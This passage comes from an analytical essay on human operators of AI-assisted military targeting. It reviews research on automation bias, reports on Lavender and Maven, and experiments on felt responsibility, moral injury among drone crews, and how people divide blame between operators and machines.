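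The harder rounds had different time limits and image quality, and they always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of haste, poor images and tiredness. Changing one's answer is also not always a mistake. In five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

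Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

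The cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and many people had started using AI tools in the meantime. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although the model adjusts for this. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey, so their results may not show how operators would respond at the end of a night shift.

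Participants deferred to a robot far more often in the simulated drone campaign described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants were first reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

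When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Across all the cases where it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot objected at random and participants' first answers were usually right, so reversing them spoiled more answers than it corrected. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing, although they had been warned when it was introduced that it could make mistakes.

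The two sets of results probably differ in large part because only the cadets could check the advice. West Point's cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol had vanished by the time the robot disagreed, and participants had only a memory in which they felt about 55% confident. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting, so the two-thirds reversal rate should not be applied to drone crews. But it seems likely that operators give way most readily when they have nothing to check the advice against.

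Advice can also change moral judgments, which no image could settle. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice, and 28 of those 30 changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. Every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked again. But the robot and the human had almost the same effect, which suggests that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague.

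### Delayed and broken links

An operator who notices a mistake still needs time for her command to reach the weapon. Signals sent between continents by satellite arrive a few seconds later than signals from a nearby aircraft, and Enemark points out that this leaves less time to divert a missile if a civilian enters the target area. Suppose a child steps into the road six seconds before impact, and it takes three seconds in total for the video to reach the operator and her command to reach the missile. Because the missile also needs time to turn away, she has less than three seconds to see the child, understand what is about to happen and react. An investigator who replays the video may think she had six seconds to act.

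An enemy can also jam the link, which is easier when the signal has to travel far. The operator then has no veto, and the aircraft follows earlier instructions, such as to circle or fly home. The Department of Defense's directive requires that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft not choose new targets if it loses communications, but it may still attack a target that an operator has already selected. If an operator approves a strike on the vehicle, loses the link and then hears from a colleague that there are children inside, she may be unable to withdraw her approval.

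She has no more control over the strike at that point than Matthias's technician had over the Mars rover. She can deserve blame only for approving it, for instance if she knew that the enemy was jamming signals in the area and approved an attack that would take 20 minutes to arrive. The people who decided what the aircraft would do without a link may deserve more of the blame.

### Twenty seconds per target

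The best-known figure for how long people review targets in a real war is 20 seconds. It comes from an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The investigation reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify people to assassinate (Fortune, 2024). In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, one unnamed source said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions. The source reported normally taking about 20 seconds over a target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure that the person was male. Abraham also reported that the army did not require officers to thoroughly check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

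The figure therefore began as one person's description of their own work, and later reports applied it more broadly. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described human reviews in general as often that brief. Other officers may well have worked in the same way, but 20 seconds is not a measured average.

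The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the account. In its reply to the Guardian, which had received the story from +972, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as "simply a database". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF later called it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful strikes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

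Outside experts disagree about whom to believe. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody outside the military can fully verify the claims unless it opens up its systems.

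The two accounts could both be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the source describes what one officer did. The 20 seconds may have come after hours of work by other analysts, or may have been the only time anyone spent on that person. An officer who adds a last check to a thorough investigation is in a very different moral position from one whose check is the only investigation.

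What the officer checked matters at least as much as how long the check took. The Philadelphia Inquirer relays +972's report that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, for example because a man had the same name as a Hamas member or had been given a member's old phone. If that is right, checking the target's sex would have caught a mistake only when the target was a woman, and an officer who spent ten minutes on that check would have caught no more of these mistakes than one who spent 20 seconds.

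### A thousand targets in a day

*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Manson that AI initially screened data so that analysts could focus on verification, and that it did not make targeting decisions.

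A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds. That is the average interval between targets, not the time anyone spent reviewing them, so it is not comparable to Lavender's 20 seconds. If 50 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target. Staff may also have studied many of the targets long before the war, since sites such as air bases stay in one place. But they could have studied a few hundred sites carefully and barely looked at some others, and the average would not show the difference.

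The total does give an idea of the workload. At half an hour of one person's time per target, the first day's targets alone would have taken 500 hours of work. Whether Central Command had that much time depends on how many people it assigned, and software like Maven can reduce the number needed. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before 2026 to match, with 20 people, the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. At that ratio, each person handles a hundred times as many targets, and can examine each one as carefully as before only if the software does 99% of the work.

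Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that AI helped turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. Commanders could use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to strike more of them. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. His opinion is informed, but he did not give a measured time. Records of how many minutes reviewers spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected, would be much better evidence of how carefully they worked than the number of targets struck.

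More time would not fix every error, because an operator can look at a sharp image of a building for an hour without learning that the intelligence about it is years old. O'Connor cites media reports that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

### When software helps the operator

People also make deadly mistakes without software. Holbrook's laboratory participants got more than a quarter of their identifications wrong before they received the robot's input. Suppose an operator correctly identifies 72 vehicles in 100 by herself and her software correctly identifies 90. If she always follows the software, she will make 18 fewer mistakes, so it would be odd to accuse her of automation bias. The accusation makes sense only if she relies on the software more than its accuracy justifies. To know whether she does, she needs to know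 how accurate it is for the kind of vehicle she is looking at, in the same light and from the same angle.

Fast software can also give an operator information she would otherwise get too late. The Washington Institute cites the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, who credits AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He was talking about threats to American crews, but a warning that a family has just entered a building could presumably reach an operator just as fast.

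Some operators may trust software too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also report an experiment in which cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust.

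Those percentages are probably too high. The researchers say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, so they would have received AI advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the software.

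There is less evidence that AI has made real strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology reduced harm to civilians, which increased after its introduction. The fighting may have changed at the same time, so the increase does not prove that the software was at fault, but it is a reason not to assume that better tools automatically protect people.

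Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software that only copies what targeting staff already do can reproduce those errors faster. He thinks tools could help prevent them, but militaries seldom ask developers for features to protect civilians.

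## How responsible operators feel

Software that advises an operator or narrows her choices can change how responsible she feels for the result. Researchers have measured this change in simulations, where nobody gets hurt. Most evidence about guilt after real strikes comes from research on the mental health of drone crews.

### A crash that nobody could prevent

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying by itself, along with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. In every video the drone got into trouble, for example because its camera failed or the weather turned. A sound warned the participant, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The participant then had seven seconds to choose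 one or reject them all.

Participants were in four groups, which could choose from one, two, four or all six of the actions. A simulated AI system greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available, so people with a single option could succeed just by clicking it. After each decision, participants learned whether they had saved the drone or why it had crashed. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

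Faas and colleagues found that people with a single option felt much less responsible than everyone else, while the groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. In a test that ranked all the answers, the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranks, a large effect (H = 98.87, p < .001, N = 274). With about 70 people in each group, the study could still have missed a modest difference between having two options and having six. People with a single option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had been less able to foresee or understand it, which fits the causal and epistemic conditions for deserving blame.

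The single-option group was also the only one to decide significantly more accurately in the first nine videos, and it decided faster. Its only option was always right, so its accuracy shows little more than that people clicked on it. Having fewer options may have helped the other groups slightly. In a different analysis of the same participants, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) found that people with six options initially chose correctly about 15 percentage points less often than people with two, although the gap had closed by the ninth video.

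Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the tenth video suggests otherwise. In that video, every option led to a crash. Participants with six options were as unable to save the drone as those with one, so they deserved no more blame, but they probably felt more responsible. A choice in which no option can improve the outcome is a pseudo-choice, and it seems that a pseudo-choice can make people feel responsible if they do not recognise it as one. This evidence is imperfect. Participants with several options had already made nine real choices, and some had crashed the drone through their own mistakes, so they may have had those crashes in mind when they answered.

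The paper is inconsistent about how participants judged the AI. According to the abstract, their judgments of the AI and its developer did not change with the number of options. The results section reports no significant effect for the developer, but a significant one for the AI (H = 11.35, p < .01), with a difference between the groups with one and six options. This effect is small, at about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Judgments of the AI reportedly "varied more" with one option, so it is unclear whether people in that group held the AI more responsible or just disagreed more about it. Either way, they do not seem to have shifted most of their own responsibility to the machine. They may have thought that nobody was very responsible for the crash.

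The counts of rejected actions don't match either. The results list 22, 11, 6 and 11 rejections in the four groups, a total of 50, but the discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. The figure of 2,800 matches ten decisions each by the 280 people the researchers recruited. After they excluded six people, the total would be 2,740. By any of these counts, participants rejected all the actions in less than 2% of decisions.

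Participants had little reason to reject every action, since doing so never saved the drone. The operator in the vehicle example also has only one action to approve, the strike her software proposes, but her veto can save a family. This gives her a meaningful choice, so the experiment does not show that she would feel less responsible.

There are other reasons for caution. The participants were civilians who presumably had little experience with drones, and the worst they could do was crash a simulated delivery drone. They reported how responsible they felt by rating their agreement with one sentence, which didn't contain the word "morally". People say that a faulty brake was responsible for an accident without morally blaming it, so it is also a stretch for Faas and colleagues to infer from the ratings that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. The questionnaire also asked how much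 participants thought they were to blame and should be punished. Those answers would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report them.

In their earlier paper, Faas and colleagues report that having only one option also made people feel less autonomous and find the task less meaningful, and that these effects grew over the ten videos. The study took about 40 minutes, but a real operator could spend months clicking the only available button, and might well stop caring whether it was the right one.

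### Cadets who take advice

Military software more often advises operators than removes their options. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of advice on 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. They released this pilot study as a preprint, without peer review.

The cadets played drone operators on a simulated battlefield, a grid that showed their own side's soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If they held fire when an enemy was present, the enemy would kill five soldiers. If they attacked, they would kill the enemy, but in the morally difficult trials they might also kill 10, 20 or 30 of their own soldiers. The probability ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on how close the soldiers were.

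The cadets did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the software only marked the danger zone around the enemy. At the middle level, it also displayed the risk to the soldiers on a coloured scale. At the highest level, it marked the danger zone and recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses. For example, if attacking had a 30% chance of killing 20 soldiers, an expected loss of six, and holding fire would lose five, the software would recommend holding fire.

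After each set of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from -100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average was 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the study cannot show that recommendations lower felt responsibility more than the risk scale does. Even with recommendations, the cadets still felt largely responsible, since 59 is about four-fifths of the way up the scale.

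Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing things to happen through one's own voluntary actions. They measured it indirectly because people asked directly about responsibility may give the answer they think they should. After each decision, the cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay between their key press and the tone. People tend to perceive such a delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, an effect called *intentional binding*. In a 2012 flight simulator study, Berberian and colleagues had found that people's sense of agency fell as automation increased, so Salatino and colleagues expected the cadets to perceive longer delays when the software did more.

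The software lowered the cadets' ratings of their responsibility but not the indirect measure of their sense of agency. The two measures may capture different things, since a cadet can know that she pressed the key and still think that the software shares responsibility for the decision. The indirect measure may also have been a poor one for this task, because it concerned the cadets' control over a tone that sounded whether or not they attacked. Another result adds to that doubt. Salatino and colleagues had predicted a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials, but the cadets underestimated the delay by 119 milliseconds in those trials and by about 146 in the easy ones, which suggests a weaker sense of agency in the difficult trials.

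The cadets did not become noticeably more willing to fire as they felt less responsible. In the morally difficult trials they attacked 54% of the time, and the level of help did not significantly affect this rate. Across all the trials, they chose the option with the lower expected losses 94% of the time with the least help, 93% with the risk scale and 96% with recommendations. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendations was significant. The software's recommendations therefore made the cadets feel less responsible without making their decisions worse, although these recommendations were sound and a cadet who distrusted one could do the arithmetic herself.

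A later experiment added civilians and time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the same academy to decide whether to attack groups of enemies, sometimes at a risk to civilians, infrastructure or their own side. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. On the same scale from -100 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at an average of 75 without advice and 69 with it. The average was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4.

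These differences are statistically significant but small. Six points is 3% of the scale, and the pilot found a fall of 25 points. The difference may be smaller in the later study because participants rated their responsibility after every decision, while those in the pilot gave one rating for a whole set of trials and may have been judging the arrangement in general. The slight fall under time pressure seems reasonable, since a person who has four seconds to think has less control over her decision. Participants also saw whether each decision had turned out well or badly before they rated it. The paper does not report a comparison of the ratings after good and bad outcomes, which would have shown whether operators blame themselves for bad luck.

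The cadets rated themselves less responsible when they received advice, even though they always had a choice, whereas people overseeing the delivery drone felt less responsible only when they had no choice at all. Two differences may explain this. Each cadet worked both with and without the advice and could compare the two, while each person overseeing the delivery drone experienced only one arrangement. Greying out a few bad options is also a weaker form of advice than recommending one action. Together, the results tentatively suggest that advice makes operators feel somewhat less responsible, and that removing every alternative makes them feel much less responsible.

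### Moral injury and post-traumatic stress

None of these participants had killed anyone. Operators who have killed can suffer moral injury, a lasting psychological harm from a violation of their deepest moral beliefs. *Chaplaincy, Spiritual Care and Moral Injury* (2018) defines it as harm that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent, witness or learn about inhumane acts, or when someone they trusted with authority betrays what is right. Its core symptoms are guilt, shame, loss of trust and loss of meaning.

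Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. People with PTSD have intrusive memories, avoid reminders of the event, suffer changes in mood and thinking, and are constantly on edge. A soldier with PTSD from an ambush may panic at loud noises without believing that she did anything wrong, whereas a drone operator with moral injury may be unable to forgive herself even though she was never in danger. A person can have both conditions, and *Compromised Conscience*, a 2021 review of research on firefighters, paramedics and police officers, notes that studies have linked them.

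A moral injury does not show that the person did wrong. *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, an article from January 2026, notes that people may feel they have violated their own moral beliefs even when they followed the rules of engagement. The careful operator who killed a family hidden under a tarpaulin could suffer a moral injury although she deserves no blame, while a careless colleague who never thinks about the people in the vehicle may not. It would therefore be a mistake for an inquiry to treat an operator's distress as evidence of wrongdoing or her calm as a sign of innocence.

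### How many drone operators suffer

The available figures on drone crews mainly concern PTSD. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of Chinese military hospitals, cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. The review compares this with rates of 10% to 18% among combat troops who had been deployed. The comparison is rough because the review does not specify what period those rates cover.

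The same review contradicts itself on whether drone operators are better off than combat troops. It says that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, but it also cites research by Hernando Ortega in which no operator met the full diagnostic criteria for PTSD. Its table of differences between the two groups lists social isolation as protecting drone crews, which must be a mistake, since the text describes isolation as one of their main problems. The review's most specific figure is 8.2%, but this should not be taken as the rate for drone crews in general.

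Xue and colleagues suggest three explanations for a lower rate. Operators may hide their symptoms because of stigma, distance may really protect them from the worst of combat, or they may not qualify for the diagnosis because nobody threatened their lives. But the American diagnostic manual also counts repeated exposure to the gruesome details of traumatic events, including exposure through a screen if it is part of the person's job. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether an operator who has watched dozens of strikes meets this requirement.

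Operators may feel guilt even if few of them have PTSD. According to Xue and colleagues, crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance, and brood more after missions, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. Some strike crews repeatedly review footage of their strikes. Surveillance crews struggle mainly with helplessness when they cannot intervene and emotional exhaustion from watching so much suffering. An operator whose veto fails to reach the weapon might feel much the same, since failing to prevent a death can also cause moral injury.

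The difference between the two kinds of crew suggests that guilt depends on what operators do and not only on what they see. But Xue and colleagues call some of this evidence preliminary, and strike crews may differ from surveillance crews in other ways, such as who volunteers for the work. The comparison also does not isolate guilt about civilians, because an operator may feel guilty about killing a lawful target. The review says that awareness of possible civilian casualties may haunt operators long after a mission, but it gives no figure for how many operators who killed civilians felt guilty or for how long. Militaries have the mission records needed for a better study, which would compare operators in the same job after strikes that killed civilians and after strikes that did not.

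Research on other occupations shows only that events that could cause a moral injury are common. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* reports a survey of 1,232 military veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, 47.3% of whom had been exposed to such events. That figure includes people who were exposed but not injured, and few of the respondents are likely to have operated drones.

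### Reassurance, praise and shared blame

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether reassurance, praise or sharing the blame eases operators' distress. Studies of other groups, including soldiers, have linked social support to a lower risk of PTSD, and Xue and colleagues think remote crews suffer because they lack the companionship that deployed troops have. That is a reason to give operators someone to talk to, but it doesn't show what that person should say.

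Whether reassurance helps an operator probably depends on what she feels guilty about. If she thinks she should have seen a family hidden under a tarpaulin, a colleague can go through the video with her and show her that nobody could have. This corrects a factual mistake and may ease her guilt. If she already knows that she could not have seen them, hearing that the strike was lawful may not help, since she never thought otherwise. If she approved the strike without looking, the claim that she did nothing wrong is false. She may know this and stop trusting whoever said it.

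Praise carries a similar risk. A commander may commend a crew for a successful mission that one member remembers mainly because she killed a child. The praise might comfort her, or it might convince her that her commander does not know what happened or does not care. It would be worse if the commander praised the crew in public and then blamed them when the child's death became known, because betrayal by a trusted authority can itself cause a moral injury.

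Telling an operator that others share the blame is more likely to help when it is true. An analyst may have misidentified the vehicle, a commander may have set a short deadline, and the software may have displayed the wrong label. An operator who has been blaming herself for all of it could be relieved to learn how many other people had a part in it. But her own blame doesn't necessarily shrink because others are also to blame. If two operators see a child in the road and either could stop the strike, but neither does, each may be fully to blame for the child's death.

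The experiments with cadets offer limited support for the idea that sharing a decision eases guilt. The cadets felt less responsible when software advised them, but the experiments did not measure distress. Guilt is a core symptom of moral injury, so an operator who feels less responsible would plausibly suffer less after a strike that kills civilians. Experiments on a simulated battlefield cannot show how large or lasting this benefit would be. An operator might feel little responsibility when she accepts the software's advice, then later blame herself for having trusted it.

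### Relief or moral loss

Feeling less responsible might make operators more willing to cause harm. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a January 2026 article, observes that people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm or explain it away, perhaps by telling themselves that "the system decided".

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, an experiment on sharing money, illustrates the worry. Participants decided how much to give to another person and could choose to involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, even though people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it. This counts against the possibility that the AI mainly attracted people who already meant to give little. It looks as though some participants wanted to keep the money without feeling selfish, and the AI made that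 easier.

Keeping a little money is very different from approving a strike, and the Belgian cadets did not attack significantly more often when software advised them. But the cadets had little to gain by shifting responsibility to the software. A tired operator with forty more vehicles to review would have a motive to do so, because it would spare her from checking each one.

Feeling less responsible can be good or bad for an operator, depending partly on how responsible she is. In the tenth video of the delivery experiment, people with a single option were right not to feel very responsible, and it would have been kinder and more accurate if the other participants had felt the same way. Similarly, if an operator watches a missile hit a bus when her stop control is broken, relieving her guilt removes an undeserved burden. But if the control worked and she did not use it because the software's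 confidence seemed high, feeling less responsible would keep her from seeing a failure she could learn from.

Even operators who did nothing wrong might lose something if they felt nothing about the harm they caused. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people will try to console him, but they would find it odd if he accepted the consolation too readily. Williams called the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. It differs from guilt because the driver can have it without believing he did wrong.

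Agent-regret seems like the right response for the careful operator who killed the hidden family. She can wish that someone else had approved the strike, want to know the victims' names and perhaps want to apologise to their relatives, without condemning herself. It may be hard to keep that regret from turning into guilt, and nobody should demand that she feel regret or judge her by how much she shows. But if she came to attribute the deaths to the software alone, she would feel less pain but no longer recognise that she had killed the family.

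## How other people divide blame between operator and machine

When a strike kills civilians, relatives, journalists and commanders judge the operator too. Psychologists study this by asking people to read a short story about a harmful decision and rate how much blame each character deserves. Many of the stories compare a human pilot with a machine that does the pilot's job. Because these stories have no operator supervising the machine, they don't show how people would divide blame between the two.

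### A child near the target

In one of these stories, the decision-maker must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, putting a child's life at risk, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker is a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence (AI). *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys using this story, and was republished as a book chapter in 2019.

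Many participants did not accept that a machine could be morally judged. Only 72% were comfortable judging the AI and 51% the autonomous drone. The comparison with the human pilot includes only those people, so it leaves out about half of those who read about the drone. Much of the resistance may come from the word "drone", which could suggest a passive metal device rather than something that makes decisions.

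More than 80% of the remaining participants thought the decision-maker should launch, whether it was a person or a machine. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports the same agreement across research on life-and-death decisions, with people who are willing to judge machines wanting them to follow the norms that apply to humans. But participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, while they blamed the machines about equally for either. They apparently gave a machine no credit for making the choice most of them recommended.

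Malle and colleagues tentatively suggest that the difference arises because people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command. A pilot who launches seems to have her superiors' backing, which helps to justify the risk to the child, while one who cancels seems to go against them. People less readily imagine an AI as a subordinate, so they neither excuse it for launching nor resent it for cancelling. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, people should blame a pilot less for cancelling when they know that her commanders left the decision to her.

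An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, used a dilemma in which acting sacrifices one person to save four, and doing nothing lets the four die. Participants blamed humans more for acting and robots more for doing nothing. Participants in the strike dilemma blamed the human more for not firing.

The two results conflict only if cancelling a strike counts as doing nothing. Cancelling a planned strike changes the course of events, and an operator on the loop has to act to stop it. So although people tend to blame others more for acting than for failing to act, that tendency does not predict how they will judge a veto, because their judgment depends on what they think would have happened without it.

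The strike dilemma suggests that people can blame an operator more for vetoing a strike than for approving it, even when the veto protects a child. That may hold only when most onlookers favour the strike, as these participants did. The participants also knew that the terrorists and the child were there, whereas the operator in the vehicle example does not know who is inside.

### Surrendering soldiers in three countries

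Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers into an experiment. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot who bombs the soldiers is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. The researchers recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany. They excluded those who failed an attention test, rushed through the story or were not native speakers of the survey language, leaving 307. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

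Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the human pilot much more responsible than the AI, a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations. Even so, the AI's average responsibility rating was significantly above the midpoint of the scale, contrary to Sparrow's expectation that people would balk at calling a machine morally responsible.

Participants considered the general, by contrast, 0.65 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent Woods. The average for pilot and general together barely changed, and the difference of 0.16 was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to have moved some of the pilot's responsibility to the general when a machine replaced the human pilot.

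They moved only part of the blame to the general who sent the AI, who still received a lower rating than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. Kneer and Christen connect this with an experiment by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. But Kneer and Christen also claim that people partly excuse a commander who works with an autonomous system instead of another human, and their own results show the reverse. It would be more accurate to say that people judge a commander more harshly when he uses a machine, but then judge no human as harshly as they judge Woods.

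Results were similar in the three countries. The gap between the human pilot and the AI was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, but the difference between countries fell just short of significance (p = .088). Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible in both versions, while Americans and Germans clearly did so only when he had sent the AI. The combined rating for pilot and general is less certain within each country. In Germany it differed by 0.33 standard deviations between the versions, and a test with 117 people would miss a real difference of that size more than half the time.

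Kneer and Christen point out that all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies, so the agreement among them does not show that people everywhere judge alike. Surveys would be particularly useful in places such as Somalia, where others launch the strikes and the respondents' relatives might be hit.

Nobody in the story watches EMEX2 or could stop it. If an operator had been watching the video and could have stopped EMEX2, participants might have shifted the pilot's responsibility to her rather than to the general.

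### When a person supervises the machine

*Attributing Blame to Robots*, a study of workplace accidents by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan, comes closer to the operator's situation. Participants read about tasks that a human and a robot had failed at together, and divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. There were 164 of them, according to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved in workplace safety incidents?* The study's abstract, which Inverse reproduced, reports that people generally blamed the human most. They gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the surroundings, but gave an autonomous one almost as much as they gave the human.

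NC State, the researchers' university, described the result more strongly, saying that participants "usually blamed the robot" when they read that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. This seems to conflict with the abstract, in which even an autonomous robot gets slightly less blame than the human, unless the university was describing only some of the stories. In both accounts, people judge someone who uses a tool differently from someone who watches a machine work.

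It is less clear whether people blame the human less when they blame the machine more. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart had 347 Americans judge a farm robot that knowingly took a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. People blamed the robot much more if it could form ideas about what humans think and feel. They also judged the company that owned such a robot less reckless and its conduct less wrong. Kneer and Stuart conclude that blame shifts from user to machine, but people blamed the company only slightly less, and the difference was not quite significant (p = .055).

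*Hazardous machinery*, which reports three experiments, found no such shift. In one of them, a military robot was involved in a civilian's death. People blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about the same amount either way. If that holds for weapons in general, a military that buys more sophisticated software should not expect the public to blame its operators less.

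Blaming one party can still reduce blame for the other. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, a human and a machine acted independently, and either could break a norm. Participants blamed whichever one broke it, and they blamed humans and machines to the same degree. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

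This seems a sensible way to judge, and it would help careful operators whose software fails. But supervising a machine differs from acting alongside one. An operator who misses the software's mistake has arguably broken a norm herself, because catching mistakes is her job. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) deals with cars in which a human and a machine share control. When one driver made a mistake and the other missed the chance to correct it, participants blamed machine drivers less than human ones, for reasons that remain unknown.

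### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

The most direct test of the operator's position uses a hospital scenario. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment with 260 people about an AI system that decides which patients need care first. The system wrongly gives one patient a low priority, and the patient dies. The story has three versions, with a nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

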